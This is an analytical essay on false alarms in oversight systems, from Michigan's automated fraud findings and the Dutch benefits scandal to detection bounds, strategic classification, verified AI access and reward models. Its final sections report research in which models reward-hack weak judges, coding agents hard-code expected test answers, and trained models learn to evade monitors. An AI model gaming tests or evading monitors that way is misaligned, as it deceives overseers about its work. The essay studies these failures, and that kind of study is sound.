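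Many people had good reasons not to answer the questionnaires. MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, so some questionnaires went to people who no longer received benefits. Questionnaires often went to old addresses or to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to check. If 60% of honest people and 70% of fraudsters fail to answer, a missing reply raises the odds of fraud by less than 20%.

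Gerdes (2016), in *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes an audit that suggests how often the agency treated silence as fraud. The state's Auditor General sampled 60 findings, and in 46 of them the claimant had not replied. Those 46 concerned 22 people, whose penalties averaged about $8,400. The agency had not warned them that it would treat a failure to reply as fraud.

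In addition to these faults, the system was deliberately hardened. A contractor, CSG, had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh. Their concern was reasonable. If a missed fraud costs the state the overpayment and a false finding costs an honest claimant four times that sum, k is 4, and the agency should be 80% sure before it acts. MiDAS could not apply such a standard because it had no way to judge whether a claimant had intended to mislead anyone.

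We can't say how many of the 44,000 reversals resulted from a wish to be stricter and how many from bad evidence. The averaging would have harmed honest people under any policy that relied on it. Treating silence as guilt is closer to lowering the threshold for finding fraud, because the agency acted on almost no evidence of intent.

### Why Michigan's errors lasted

The agency had little financial reason to look for mistakes. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. Some of that money came from people who had committed fraud, and the growth doesn't prove that anyone designed MiDAS to raise revenue. But an agency that considers only its own budget gains from a false fraud finding that nobody challenges, so under the spam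 researchers' formula it would have no reason to avoid such findings.

Few people challenged the findings. Appeals had settled 4,955 cases from the period, compared with the 62,784 unappealed cases that the agency reviewed. Lawson lists several obstacles to appealing. The agency did not explain in its notices why it thought a false statement was intentional, or mention that people could appeal after the 30-day deadline if they had a good reason. Many learned of the accusation only after the deadline, sometimes when the state was already taking money from their wages or tax refunds.

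People who did appeal joined a backlog of cases waiting for a judge, which reached more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to the state audit (FOX 17, 2016). Kohl says that years later the agency still treated many old findings as final, even if the claimant had never received the decision.

Lawson refused to let one group of claimants sue on behalf of all the others, because MiDAS had failed people in too many different ways. A court would have had to examine the details of each person's case. One of the named claimants, Patti Jo Cahoo, owed $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380 after a questionnaire in her online account went unanswered. She said she had not known about it, but someone had checked the account 22 times before the agency made its decision. Sutton (2023), later writing for a federal appeals court, ruled that two agency supervisors were not liable to the claimants who remained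 in that case, because the procedures those claimants faced had not violated clearly established law.

Refunds arrived slowly. The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds in August 2017. A court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings had ended (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

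### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials and courts made similar mistakes without leaving the decisions to a computer. The tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020) reports that the office demanded tens of thousands of euros from them, denied them debt relief and obstructed their attempts to get redress.

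A committee of the Dutch House of Representatives investigated the affair in *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). The Associated Press reported that the committee found an innocent administrative error could be enough to start a fraud investigation. The government resigned in January 2021.

The number of victims is harder to establish in the Dutch case than in Michigan. DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the authorities labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters. The number of people later compensated is not a reliable count of victims, because the compensation scheme also made errors.

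Hardening against fraud clearly contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) traces the tax office's more aggressive approach partly to public anger over an earlier case of benefit fraud involving Bulgarians. Suspicion fell especially on people without Dutch nationality, and the tax office also illegally discriminated against families with dual nationality. Dual nationality is a poor sign of fraud, so using it would have made honest families look more suspicious without helping much to identify cheating.

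Under the law's "all or nothing" approach, a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole allowance. Someone with a €10,000 allowance and €200 of missing payments might have to repay all €10,000. The rule could leave parents with ruinous debts over minor errors, but it did not affect how often officials suspected honest parents.

A later, wider inquiry into Dutch fraud policy found that stricter fraud laws had led agencies to act more harshly against mistakes that were often innocent, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people” & failed the public* (2024). Cuts and the move to online forms had also left people with less help filling them in, so honest mistakes probably became more common while the authorities were becoming less willing to excuse them.

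Parents could go to court, but for years this did little to help them because the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, kept approving the all-or-nothing approach even after its consequences were known. The court apologised in 2021. Appeals can correct officials who misapply a rule, but they don't help when the judges endorse a bad rule.

### Testing the explanation

These cases suggest that false alarms increase when the operator doesn't bear the consequences and the people wrongly flagged can't easily appeal. The table lists both conditions for each control.

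| Control | Who bears most of the cost of a false alarm | What the wronged person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early filter that deletes spam | The user who installed it, and the sender | Very little, as the message is gone |
| Gmail's rules for bulk mail | The sender | Correct the settings and send again |
| Card fraud checks | The shop and the cardholder | Confirm the purchase or use another card |
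| MiDAS | The claimant | Appeal within 30 days, if the notice arrives |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The parent | Go to courts that upheld the rule |

Early spam filters are evidence that filters are more cautious about blocking honest messages when the person who sets the threshold is harmed by mistakes, even if senders cannot appeal. Users who set the threshold stood to lose legitimate messages themselves, and researchers designing for them required 99.9% certainty that a message was spam before filtering it out.

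Michigan fits both parts of the explanation, but the timing suggests that they weren't enough on their own. The agency was already collecting penalties in 2011, when the fund was small. Kohl says MiDAS then handled more fraud cases in two years than the agency had in either of the previous two decades. Before automation, the staff's discomfort with harsh penalties had restrained the agency, even though the money came from someone else. MiDAS removed much of that restraint and greatly reduced the effort each accusation took.

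Incentives also don't explain why the software averaged wages over a quarter, since a well-intentioned agency could have adopted the same bad measure of earnings. Incentives explain much better why the averaging continued for nearly two years. A bank that declined most of its customers' honest payments would hear about it within hours and lose business. Michigan's claimants could not take their unemployment insurance elsewhere, and many did not know the agency had accused them.

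The comparison has a weakness, since the two benefits systems are famous because they went wrong. Other agencies may keep the penalties they collect, offer poor appeals and still accuse few honest people. Fraud rates and the quality of evidence also differ between the controls. A fairer test would compare agencies that use the same software but differ in who keeps the penalties or how people can appeal.

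The Michigan Legislature's *MI HB4982* (2016) later required more notice and examination before a finding of fraud, and Kohl says that the state cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%. The agency had already put trained staff in charge of every decision and told them to contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information. Contacting people improves the evidence, and a smaller penalty reduces the harm from the mistakes that remain.

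The Netherlands later made the opposite error. After the government fell, turning away a real victim became a political disaster, while paying someone who had not been wronged did ministers little harm. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven people close to the scheme and on internal emails and memos. It found that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. At €30,000 each, that would come to €600 million.

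## When manipulators can imitate honest users

Michigan could have avoided many of its false fraud findings by collecting weekly wage records. But even a carefully built overseer with good evidence will reject honest people if manipulators learn to look like them. The share of these rejections it can avoid depends on how different the two groups remain.

### The smallest possible error

The *total variation distance* measures that difference. For any set of inputs, such as all messages that mention poison, we can compare the share of manipulative inputs in the set with the share of honest inputs in it. The distance, D, is the largest gap between these two shares across all possible sets. It is 0 if the two groups look exactly alike and 1 if no input could come from both. If a fair coin decides whether an input is honest or manipulative, the best possible guesser identifies which it is with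 probability (1 + D) / 2.

For any test,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − D

To prove this, let R be the set of inputs that the test rejects, H(R) the share of honest inputs that fall in R, and M(R) the share of manipulative inputs that do. The false-alarm rate is H(R) and the miss rate is 1 − M(R), so they add up to 1 − [M(R) − H(R)]. D is the largest value of M(R) − H(R) for any set R, so the sum is at least 1 − D. Rejecting some inputs at random doesn't help, because the error rates are then averages over tests without randomness.

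Statisticians know this result as Le Cam's lemma. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, restates it as a limit of D on how far the catch rate can exceed the false-alarm rate. A test reaches this limit if it rejects exactly those inputs that manipulators are more likely than honest users to send.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies the same distance to text from language models. It proves that the area under any detector's ROC curve is at most ½ + D − D²/2. As models get better at imitating people, D shrinks and this bound falls towards 0.5, which is chance. If D is 0.1, the area is at most 0.595, and a detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays also flags at least 70% of the essays students wrote themselves.

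### When only the manipulators change

In the earlier example, honest scores centre on 0 and manipulative scores on 2. D is 0.683, so the two error rates must add up to at least 31.7%. A threshold of 1 achieves this minimum, with each error rate at 15.9%. Now suppose manipulators learn to look more honest and their mean score falls to 1.

| Mean of manipulative scores | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
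|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 15.9% |

To keep misses at 15.9%, the overseer's builders have to lower the threshold to 0. The overseer then rejects half of all honest inputs, even though honest users have not changed their behavior.

The bound doesn't force the builders to make that choice. They could leave the threshold at 1 and accept more misses. Which is better depends on K, the likelihood ratio above which rejecting an input costs less than accepting it. If m is the distance between the two means, the best threshold is

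m / 2 + ln(K) / m

When m falls from 2 to 1, this threshold falls only if K is below about 2.7. If 1% of inputs are manipulative, K is that low only when a miss is more than about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad at that same 1% rate, the best threshold rises from 3.3 to 5.1, and the overseer should reject almost nobody because its evidence is then too weak to justify a rejection.

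As manipulators get better at imitating honest users, models will probably become stricter with honest users mainly where failing to catch a manipulator could do enormous harm, as in biology. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Some ordinary research also looks dangerous. To make live vaccines, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

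### Strategic classification

Research on *strategic classification* studies how far people will go to look acceptable when doing so takes money or effort. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people, and "Contestant" may then spend resources to change what Jury sees. Jury wants to judge people as they were before the change. For example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

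Researchers in this area usually call the people Jury should accept "qualified" rather than "honest", and these people may game the rule too. A small derivation, based on a model in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018), shows why they may have to.

Suppose each person has a true score x and is qualified if x is at least τ. Raising the visible score from x to y costs c(y) − c(x), where c increases with the score, and acceptance is worth 1. People will therefore pay up to 1 to be accepted. The overseer can set its threshold at the score σ for which

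c(σ) = c(τ) + 1

Anyone below τ would have to spend more than 1 to reach σ, so they don't try. Anyone at or above τ can reach it by spending 1 or less. The overseer therefore accepts every qualified person and nobody else, but qualified people with true scores between τ and σ have to spend something to reach σ.

If a loan is worth $500 to each applicant, the true cut-off is 60 and each extra point costs $50, applicants can afford to add up to 10 points, so the lender sets its threshold at 70. A qualified applicant with a true score of 62 must then spend $400 to get a loan that would have required no spending if nobody gamed the rule. The same applicant gets no loan if they don't know that scores can be inflated or refuse to inflate theirs, so the lender's decisions are perfectly accurate only if honest people inflate their scores.

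In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define *social burden* as the average effort or expense qualified people would need to be accepted. They prove that if a rule is more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best without gaming, it must also impose a higher social burden. They first show that any rule has the same effects as some threshold on the probability that a person is qualified. Lowering the threshold below 50% would only let in more people who are probably unqualified, so any gain in accuracy has to come from raising it. Qualified people then have to do more to reach the threshold, which increases the social burden.

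The most accurate threshold is therefore also the most burdensome one worth considering. Milli and colleagues suggest that a disaster relief organisation might choose a lower threshold, because people who need aid may find it very hard to change how they look to the organisation. However, aid that goes to people gaming the rule is unavailable to others.

The proof assumes that the cost of looking more qualified depends only on how qualified someone looks before and after the change. So two people who look equally qualified face the same cost, even if only one of them really is. The theorem doesn't cover evidence that is easy for honest people to provide but hard for others.

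### Who can afford to look acceptable

Costs can also differ between groups. Suppose some applicants pay $50 for each extra point and others pay $100, so the first group can afford 10 extra points and the second only 5. A threshold of 70 is right for the first group and 65 for the second. If the lender must use one threshold and chooses 67, it accepts unqualified people from the first group with true scores of 57 to 60 and rejects qualified people from the second with true scores of 60 to 62. Hu and colleagues prove that the errors go in these directions for any sensible threshold, unless one rule suits everyone.

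Manipulators may well find it easier than honest users to get a request past an overseer. A professional can reuse one successful disguise thousands of times, while an honest user may ask only once and not know which word triggered the filter.

Subsidizing the disadvantaged group can leave applicants in both groups worse off. Suppose the lender mainly wants to avoid rejecting qualified people and sets the threshold at 65. A subsidy then halves the second group's costs to $50 a point, which lets the lender raise the threshold to 70 without rejecting anyone qualified. A member of the second group with a score of 64 used to pay $100 and now pays $300, even with the subsidy. For a member of the first group with the same score, the cost rises from $50 to $300. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases, in which only the lender gains, can occur.

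Milli and colleagues examined a sample of 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so under a simple cost model, raising the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The researchers assumed the cost of improving a score instead of measuring it, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

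Designers can limit the burden. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) penalizes harmful social effects in the training objective, so designers can decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce them. In a numerical example in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024), changing the decision-maker's priorities reduced both manipulation and unfairness with little loss to the decision-maker.

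*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that noise can also remove the reason to game a rule. If the lender keeps its threshold at 60 but its measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, each extra point raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by less than 10 percentage points. That is worth less than the $50 a point costs, so nobody buys points. The applicant with a score of 62 no longer has to spend $400, but now has a 31% chance of being rejected because of measurement error.

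### Signals that are costly to fake

The total variation bound applies to a fixed body of evidence and binds only an overseer that already uses that evidence as well as possible. Many overseers could probably use their evidence better. Newer constitutional classifiers refused less traffic and had fewer serious vulnerabilities than earlier ones, and image classifiers seem to lose more accuracy in adversarial training than they need to. Nobody can calculate D for real requests to a language model, so a company can't assume that its false alarms are unavoidable.

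New evidence can also raise D itself. The most useful kind is evidence that manipulators can't imitate without defeating their own purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can make a message look more honest by removing its link to malware, but the message is then useless to the spammer. A classifier that accounted for what spammers lose by disguising their messages did better than a standard one, even when spammers gamed the system only a little.

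A signal can separate the two groups completely if the burden of sending it is less than the value of acceptance for honest users and greater than the value of acceptance for manipulators. Honest users still bear that burden. In the example with a threshold of 1, the overseer rejects 15.9% of honest inputs. If everyone has to send a signal that would end these false alarms, honest users as a group gain only if the burden is less than 15.9% of the value of acceptance. Those whom the overseer would have accepted without the signal are worse off either way.

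### Verified access

Proof of identity and profession is one such signal. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security professionals models with looser safeguards, at three levels.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but longer at present |
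| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

Applicants must put in effort and give up some privacy to get this access. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and most users must let Anthropic retain their data. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. An impostor would find these conditions hard to fake quickly, but an honest firm founded last month can't meet them either. Independent researchers can't get Red Team access, however honest their work. Approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

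Access in biology has been narrower. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals models with more permissive biology safeguards. R&D World reports that Anthropic developed the program with the US government and at first offered it by invitation only to selected US organisations.

OpenAI has similar arrangements. Its *Life science research special access program* is open only to selected institutions, and the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". For security work, individuals must pass an identity check that includes government ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey to keep their access.

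Verification helps because manipulation should be rarer among verified users, which justifies a higher threshold for them. But manipulation should then be more common among unverified users than among users as a whole. Suppose that 1% of all inputs are manipulative, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and d' is 2. Suppose also that half of the honest inputs come from verified users, and that only one verified input in 10,000 is manipulative.

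| Group | Best threshold | Honest inputs rejected | Manipulative inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without verification | 1.0 | 15.9% | 84% |
| Verified users | 3.3 | 0.05% | 10% |
| Unverified users | 0.66 | 26% | 91% |

Overall, the overseer makes fewer errors of both kinds. But it treats honest users without verification more strictly than before, because manipulative inputs now make up about 2% of their group's traffic instead of 1%. A company could keep the threshold for this group unchanged, though the overseer would then miss more manipulative inputs.

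The table also shows that a manipulator who passes the checks will usually succeed. Credentials are evidence of a person's identity, but they can't prove that person's intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*.

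### The whole conversation

An overseer can also get more evidence without asking users for documents. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that several samples from the same source can reveal whether a machine wrote them, even when one sample is not enough. Suppose some feature appears in 10 percentage points more machine-written passages than human ones. One passage is weak evidence, but a detector can count how many passages from a source have the feature. With 1,000 independent passages, a cut-off halfway between the two expected counts keeps the false-positive and false-negative rates each below 0.7%.

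The same applies to suspicion scores. If imitation has reduced d' to 1, averaging four independent scores from the same user brings it back to 2. But messages in one conversation are rarely independent. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scores raises d' to only 1.26, and adding more scores cannot raise it above 1.41.

A manipulator can also pad a conversation with innocent messages. If the system keeps counting earlier suspicious messages despite the padding, one odd question can also count against an honest user later, as happened when an old request kept triggering Fable 5's classifiers. Combining evidence across conversations would also require the company to store more of what people write.

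### Partial answers and follow-up questions

A milder response, such as Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model, reduces the harm from each false alarm without improving the evidence. Suppose a fallback answer keeps four-fifths of the value for an honest user and gives a manipulator nothing useful. With a d' of 2 and an original threshold of 1, the best threshold falls to about 0.2. The overseer now flags 42% of honest inputs instead of 15.9%, but honest users lose only about as much as if it had blocked 8.5% of their inputs. Misses also fall, from 15.9% to 3.6%.

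Flagging more honest inputs can therefore leave honest users better off on average, but only if the weaker model's answer is nearly as good as the stronger model's. For a toxicologist who needs the stronger model, the weaker model's answer may be little better than a refusal.

The overseer could also ask what the request is for before deciding. Take the case where manipulators' scores centre on 1 and the threshold is 0, so the overseer flags half of all honest inputs. Suppose it questions everyone it flags, and 95% of honest users and 60% of manipulators give a satisfactory answer, whatever their score. It would then reject 2.5% of honest inputs and catch 34% of manipulative ones. Raising the threshold to catch the same share without asking any questions would reject 7.8% of honest inputs.

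This advantage disappears if manipulators become good at inventing cover stories, perhaps with a language model's help. If 90% of them give a satisfactory answer, the overseer still rejects 2.5% of honest inputs but catches only 8.4% of manipulative ones. The overseer could catch as many with a higher threshold and no questions, while rejecting only 0.9% of honest inputs. A bank's request to confirm a payment in its app is harder to get past, because a thief with only the card number doesn't have the customer's phone.

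## Judges and reward models that reject correct work

If an overseer's verdicts are used to train another model, a false alarm can change how that model behaves afterwards. That effect can last longer than the harm from a wrongly declined bank payment, most of which ends with that payment.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model typically attempts the same problem several times. An answer-checker or a judge model scores each attempt, often 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Training then makes the attempts that scored above their average more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem.

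Developers harden judges and reward models because training tends to expose their mistakes. A model that happens to give a kind of wrong answer the judge accepts will be rewarded for it and give more answers like it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards from a weak judge rose sharply during training, while scores from an independent panel of judges rose much less.

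The honest input here is correct work, so rejecting it is a false alarm. Papers on answer-checkers usually call this a "false negative".

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Many developers use rule-based checkers, programs that compare the model's final answer with a reference answer. These checkers are hard to fool because persuasive writing can't affect the comparison. But they may reject a correct answer of "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours".

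Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such checkers on mathematics answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. That share was 22% on the hardest set and more than 40% on a set of science questions. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, so the problem may grow as models improve.

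Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *TinyV*. Of 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected, two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct. This is the share of rejections that were wrong, which can differ greatly from the share of correct answers that were rejected. If the checker had accepted 700 of 1,000 answers, and all 700 were correct, it would have rejected about 14% of the correct answers. If it had accepted only 300, all correct, it would have rejected about 47%. The most common causes of wrong rejections were answers containing ordinary words and differences in formatting and notation.

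Nobody made these checkers by hardening more lenient ones. The figures therefore show what developers give up by choosing a checker that is hard to fool, which is a slightly different question from how hardening changes an existing checker.

### Repairing the checker

Xu, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck answers that the rules rejected, much as in Anthropic's two-stage screening. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with and without TinyV. Its average score on four mathematics tests was 51.8% without TinyV and 54.5% with it. Nearly all of the gain came from one test of problems whose answers are hard to check, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%.

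The other three tests may understate the benefit. The researchers scored them with the same rule-based checker, which could reject correct answers from a model that had learned to give them in more varied forms.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues found a similar gain when they added a general-purpose language model as a second check. Their trained model's average score rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and more training with the rules alone did not reach the same score. The benefit seems to depend on the type of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that rule-based and model-based checkers train models about equally well on simple numerical answers, but that the choice matters a lot for complex ones.

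Training a checker to accept more correct answers can also make it easier to fool than rules are. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned their second checker to recognise more correct answers. It became more accurate on a fixed test, but the model being trained with it learned to exploit it and reached only 55.6%. Checkers that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool, and one of them showed no sign of reward hacking when used in training. Developers can therefore sometimes accept more correct answers without making the checker easy to exploit.

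### How strictness weakens the reward

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. The checker rejects correct work at rate a and accepts wrong work at rate b. Then

expected reward = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The slope of this reward as p increases is 1 − a − b. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.02, the slope is 0.78, so greater accuracy still raises the reward under this strict checker, but only 78% as much as under a perfect one.

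Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a simplified theory of reinforcement learning to show that training helps only if this slope, known as *Youden's index*, is positive. The trained model then eventually reaches the same accuracy as with perfect rewards, only more slowly. If the slope is negative, training makes the model worse. When the researchers corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to program, its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the theory predicted.

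False alarms and misses reduce the slope equally, but false alarms do more to slow the last part of training. The usual method divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts. The gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers is then

(1 − a − b) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the expected reward. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.02, this gap is 79% of its ideal size when the model is right half the time, but only 52% when it is right 90% of the time. By then, most of the rejected answers are correct ones, so much of the variation in reward is noise. Rad and colleagues calculate that after a long training time t, the remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/t² if the checker accepts all correct work, but only to 1/t if it rejects some.

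Strictness can also hurt early in training, when correct answers are rare. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 34% chance that at least one is correct. If the checker rejects 40% of correct answers, the chance that it rewards at least one correct attempt falls to 22%. Early in Xu, Li and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, while the language models that rechecked the answers found none for 35%.

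### Unusual solutions

These calculations assume that the checker is equally likely to reject any correct answer. Suppose instead that it accepts 98% of ordinary correct solutions and 60% of unusual correct ones. Reward still rises with accuracy, but the model can also increase it by abandoning correct solutions that are unusual.

The effect can build up quickly. A simple form of training might keep the accepted solutions and teach the model to produce each kind as often as it appears among them. If 20% of the model's correct solutions were unusual at the start, 13% would be unusual after one round and 2% after five. Over those five rounds, the share of correct solutions that the checker rejects would fall from 9.6% to 2.8%. A developer who tracked only this rate would think the checker had improved, but the rate would have fallen because the model learned to avoid solutions the checker rejects.

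Little is lost if "unusual" only means writing "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours", but the loss matters more if the unusual solution is a better proof or a new method. In practice the change can be slow. In Xu, Li and colleagues' experiments, correct answers that the checker rejected made up about 20% of all attempts on average over the whole run, and the checker was still rejecting many late in training. In Rad and colleagues' model, some narrowing happens even with a perfect checker, because the most common correct approach gradually crowds out the others.

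Experiments on the opposite error, accepting wrong answers, confirm that the pattern of mistakes can matter more than their number. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the rate of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The more problems shared it, the more the model exploited it. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. By contrast, the paper cites earlier work in which errors in up to 20% of verdicts lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

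### Judges that grade whole proofs

A rule-based checker can't grade a proof, so developers use judge models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges' verdicts on 888 model-written proofs with those of expert mathematicians. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's results.

| Judge | Flawed proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
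| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2% | 8.5% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 1.5 | 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 rejects almost twice as many flawed proofs as Opus 4.8, but the two tell valid proofs from flawed ones about equally well. They differ mainly in their threshold for rejecting a proof. All the judges would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary proofs, because the researchers chose proofs that an AI checker had found difficult to judge.

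For training, the stricter judge would still be the better of the two, because the slope of the reward is about 0.52 with GPT-5.5 and 0.34 with Opus 4.8. When the two bell curves have equal spread, the slope is steepest with the threshold midway between them, where c is zero. Hardening a lenient judge can therefore improve training even if it only lowers the threshold, as long as the threshold doesn't go far past the midpoint.

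Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, made a judge stricter and measured both kinds of error. The judge checks a proof as a whole, then in smaller and smaller pieces, and rejects it if any check finds a mistake. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, the share of correct proofs GPT-5-mini accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%, while the share of flawed proofs it caught rose from about 66% to 82%. By these figures, d' (how well the judge separates correct from flawed proofs) rose only from 1.8 to 1.9 while c fell from 0.5 to 0.1, so most of the change came from a lower threshold for rejecting proofs. The slope of the reward, which is the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed proofs, still rose from about 0.58 to 0.67.

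Some of the apparent false alarms identified real errors. The researchers reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that human graders had marked as correct. It had found a serious error that the graders missed in 10 cases and a minor one in 6, and its objection was baseless in only 4. For Qwen3-30B, a weaker judge, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The researchers were assessing their own method, but the difference between the two models is large.

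Training a judge on too many bad examples can make it too strict, much as training models only to resist pressure made them reject valid corrections. When Kong and colleagues built their own judge, most of the proofs they had paid experts to annotate were flawed, and they warn that training on these alone can bias a judge towards rejection. They had models repair some of the flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, which added about 1,200 valid examples to the original set of about 2,000.

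Few published studies test the same judge on correct answers before and after hardening. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the closest. It found that many judges, including leading commercial models, can be fooled into rewarding worthless answers. The researchers added 20,000 examples that deserved rejection to the 160,000 used to train an existing judge, and trained a new one from the same base model. The tricks they tested almost never fooled the new judge. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the original's on a standard test (94.45% versus 95.00%) and higher on a harder one (84.4% versus 82.5%).

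The extra examples evidently did not make the judge reject everything, but it may still reject more correct answers than before. If half the answers in the standard test are correct, rejecting 5 percentage points more of the correct answers and 3.9 points more of the wrong ones would produce the same small fall in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues don't report separately how often the judge rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

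### Tests that honest programs can't pass

Rejecting correct work can also encourage the cheating that a strict overseer is supposed to prevent. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 programming problems, nine of which had tests that rejected some valid solutions or contradicted the instructions. On some of those nine, an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected test answers directly into its program on four of the nine, but on only one of the other 145. Anthropic's Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the other 145. The difference is large, though nine problems is a small sample and the agents were not being trained on them.

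Judges that looked for cheating seldom flagged legitimate work. On the 145 clear problems, GPT-5 flagged one legitimate solution as cheating among 290 submissions from Codex and Claude Code.

### Monitors during training

False alarms matter more when a monitor's verdicts affect the model's rewards. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming, medical advice and biography writing, each with a loophole in its reward. They monitored the model with judge models and with probes that read its internal activity. They usually set a monitor's threshold to flag 5% of honest answers in a validation set.

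The rates on the tasks themselves were often higher. One probe's threshold came from different data, so it flagged 9.6% of honest programs when set to 5% and 40% when set to 10%. A judge for the biography task gave such coarse scores that even the most cautious usable threshold flagged 25% of honest answers.

In the programming task, a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. Let s be the share of honest attempts that succeed, h the share of cheating attempts flagged and f the share of honest attempts flagged. The average rewards are

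honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f

cheating attempt: 3.5 − 3h

Honesty earns more reward than cheating only if h − f is greater than 1 − s. When cheating began to rise sharply, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded, so h − f had to exceed 0.65. A simulated monitor that was wrong at random 10% of the time met this condition, and honesty earned 1.25 points while cheating earned 0.80. If only 20% of honest attempts had succeeded, honesty and cheating would have earned the same under that monitor. The probe set to 5% caught 51% of cheating, so cheating earned about 2.0 points and honesty 1.3.

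Most runs that used penalties from the ordinary probe or judge still ended in cheating. The models' honest programming ability barely changed and ended far below that of models trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues attribute this mainly to models learning to evade the monitors, so false alarms were probably a smaller cause.

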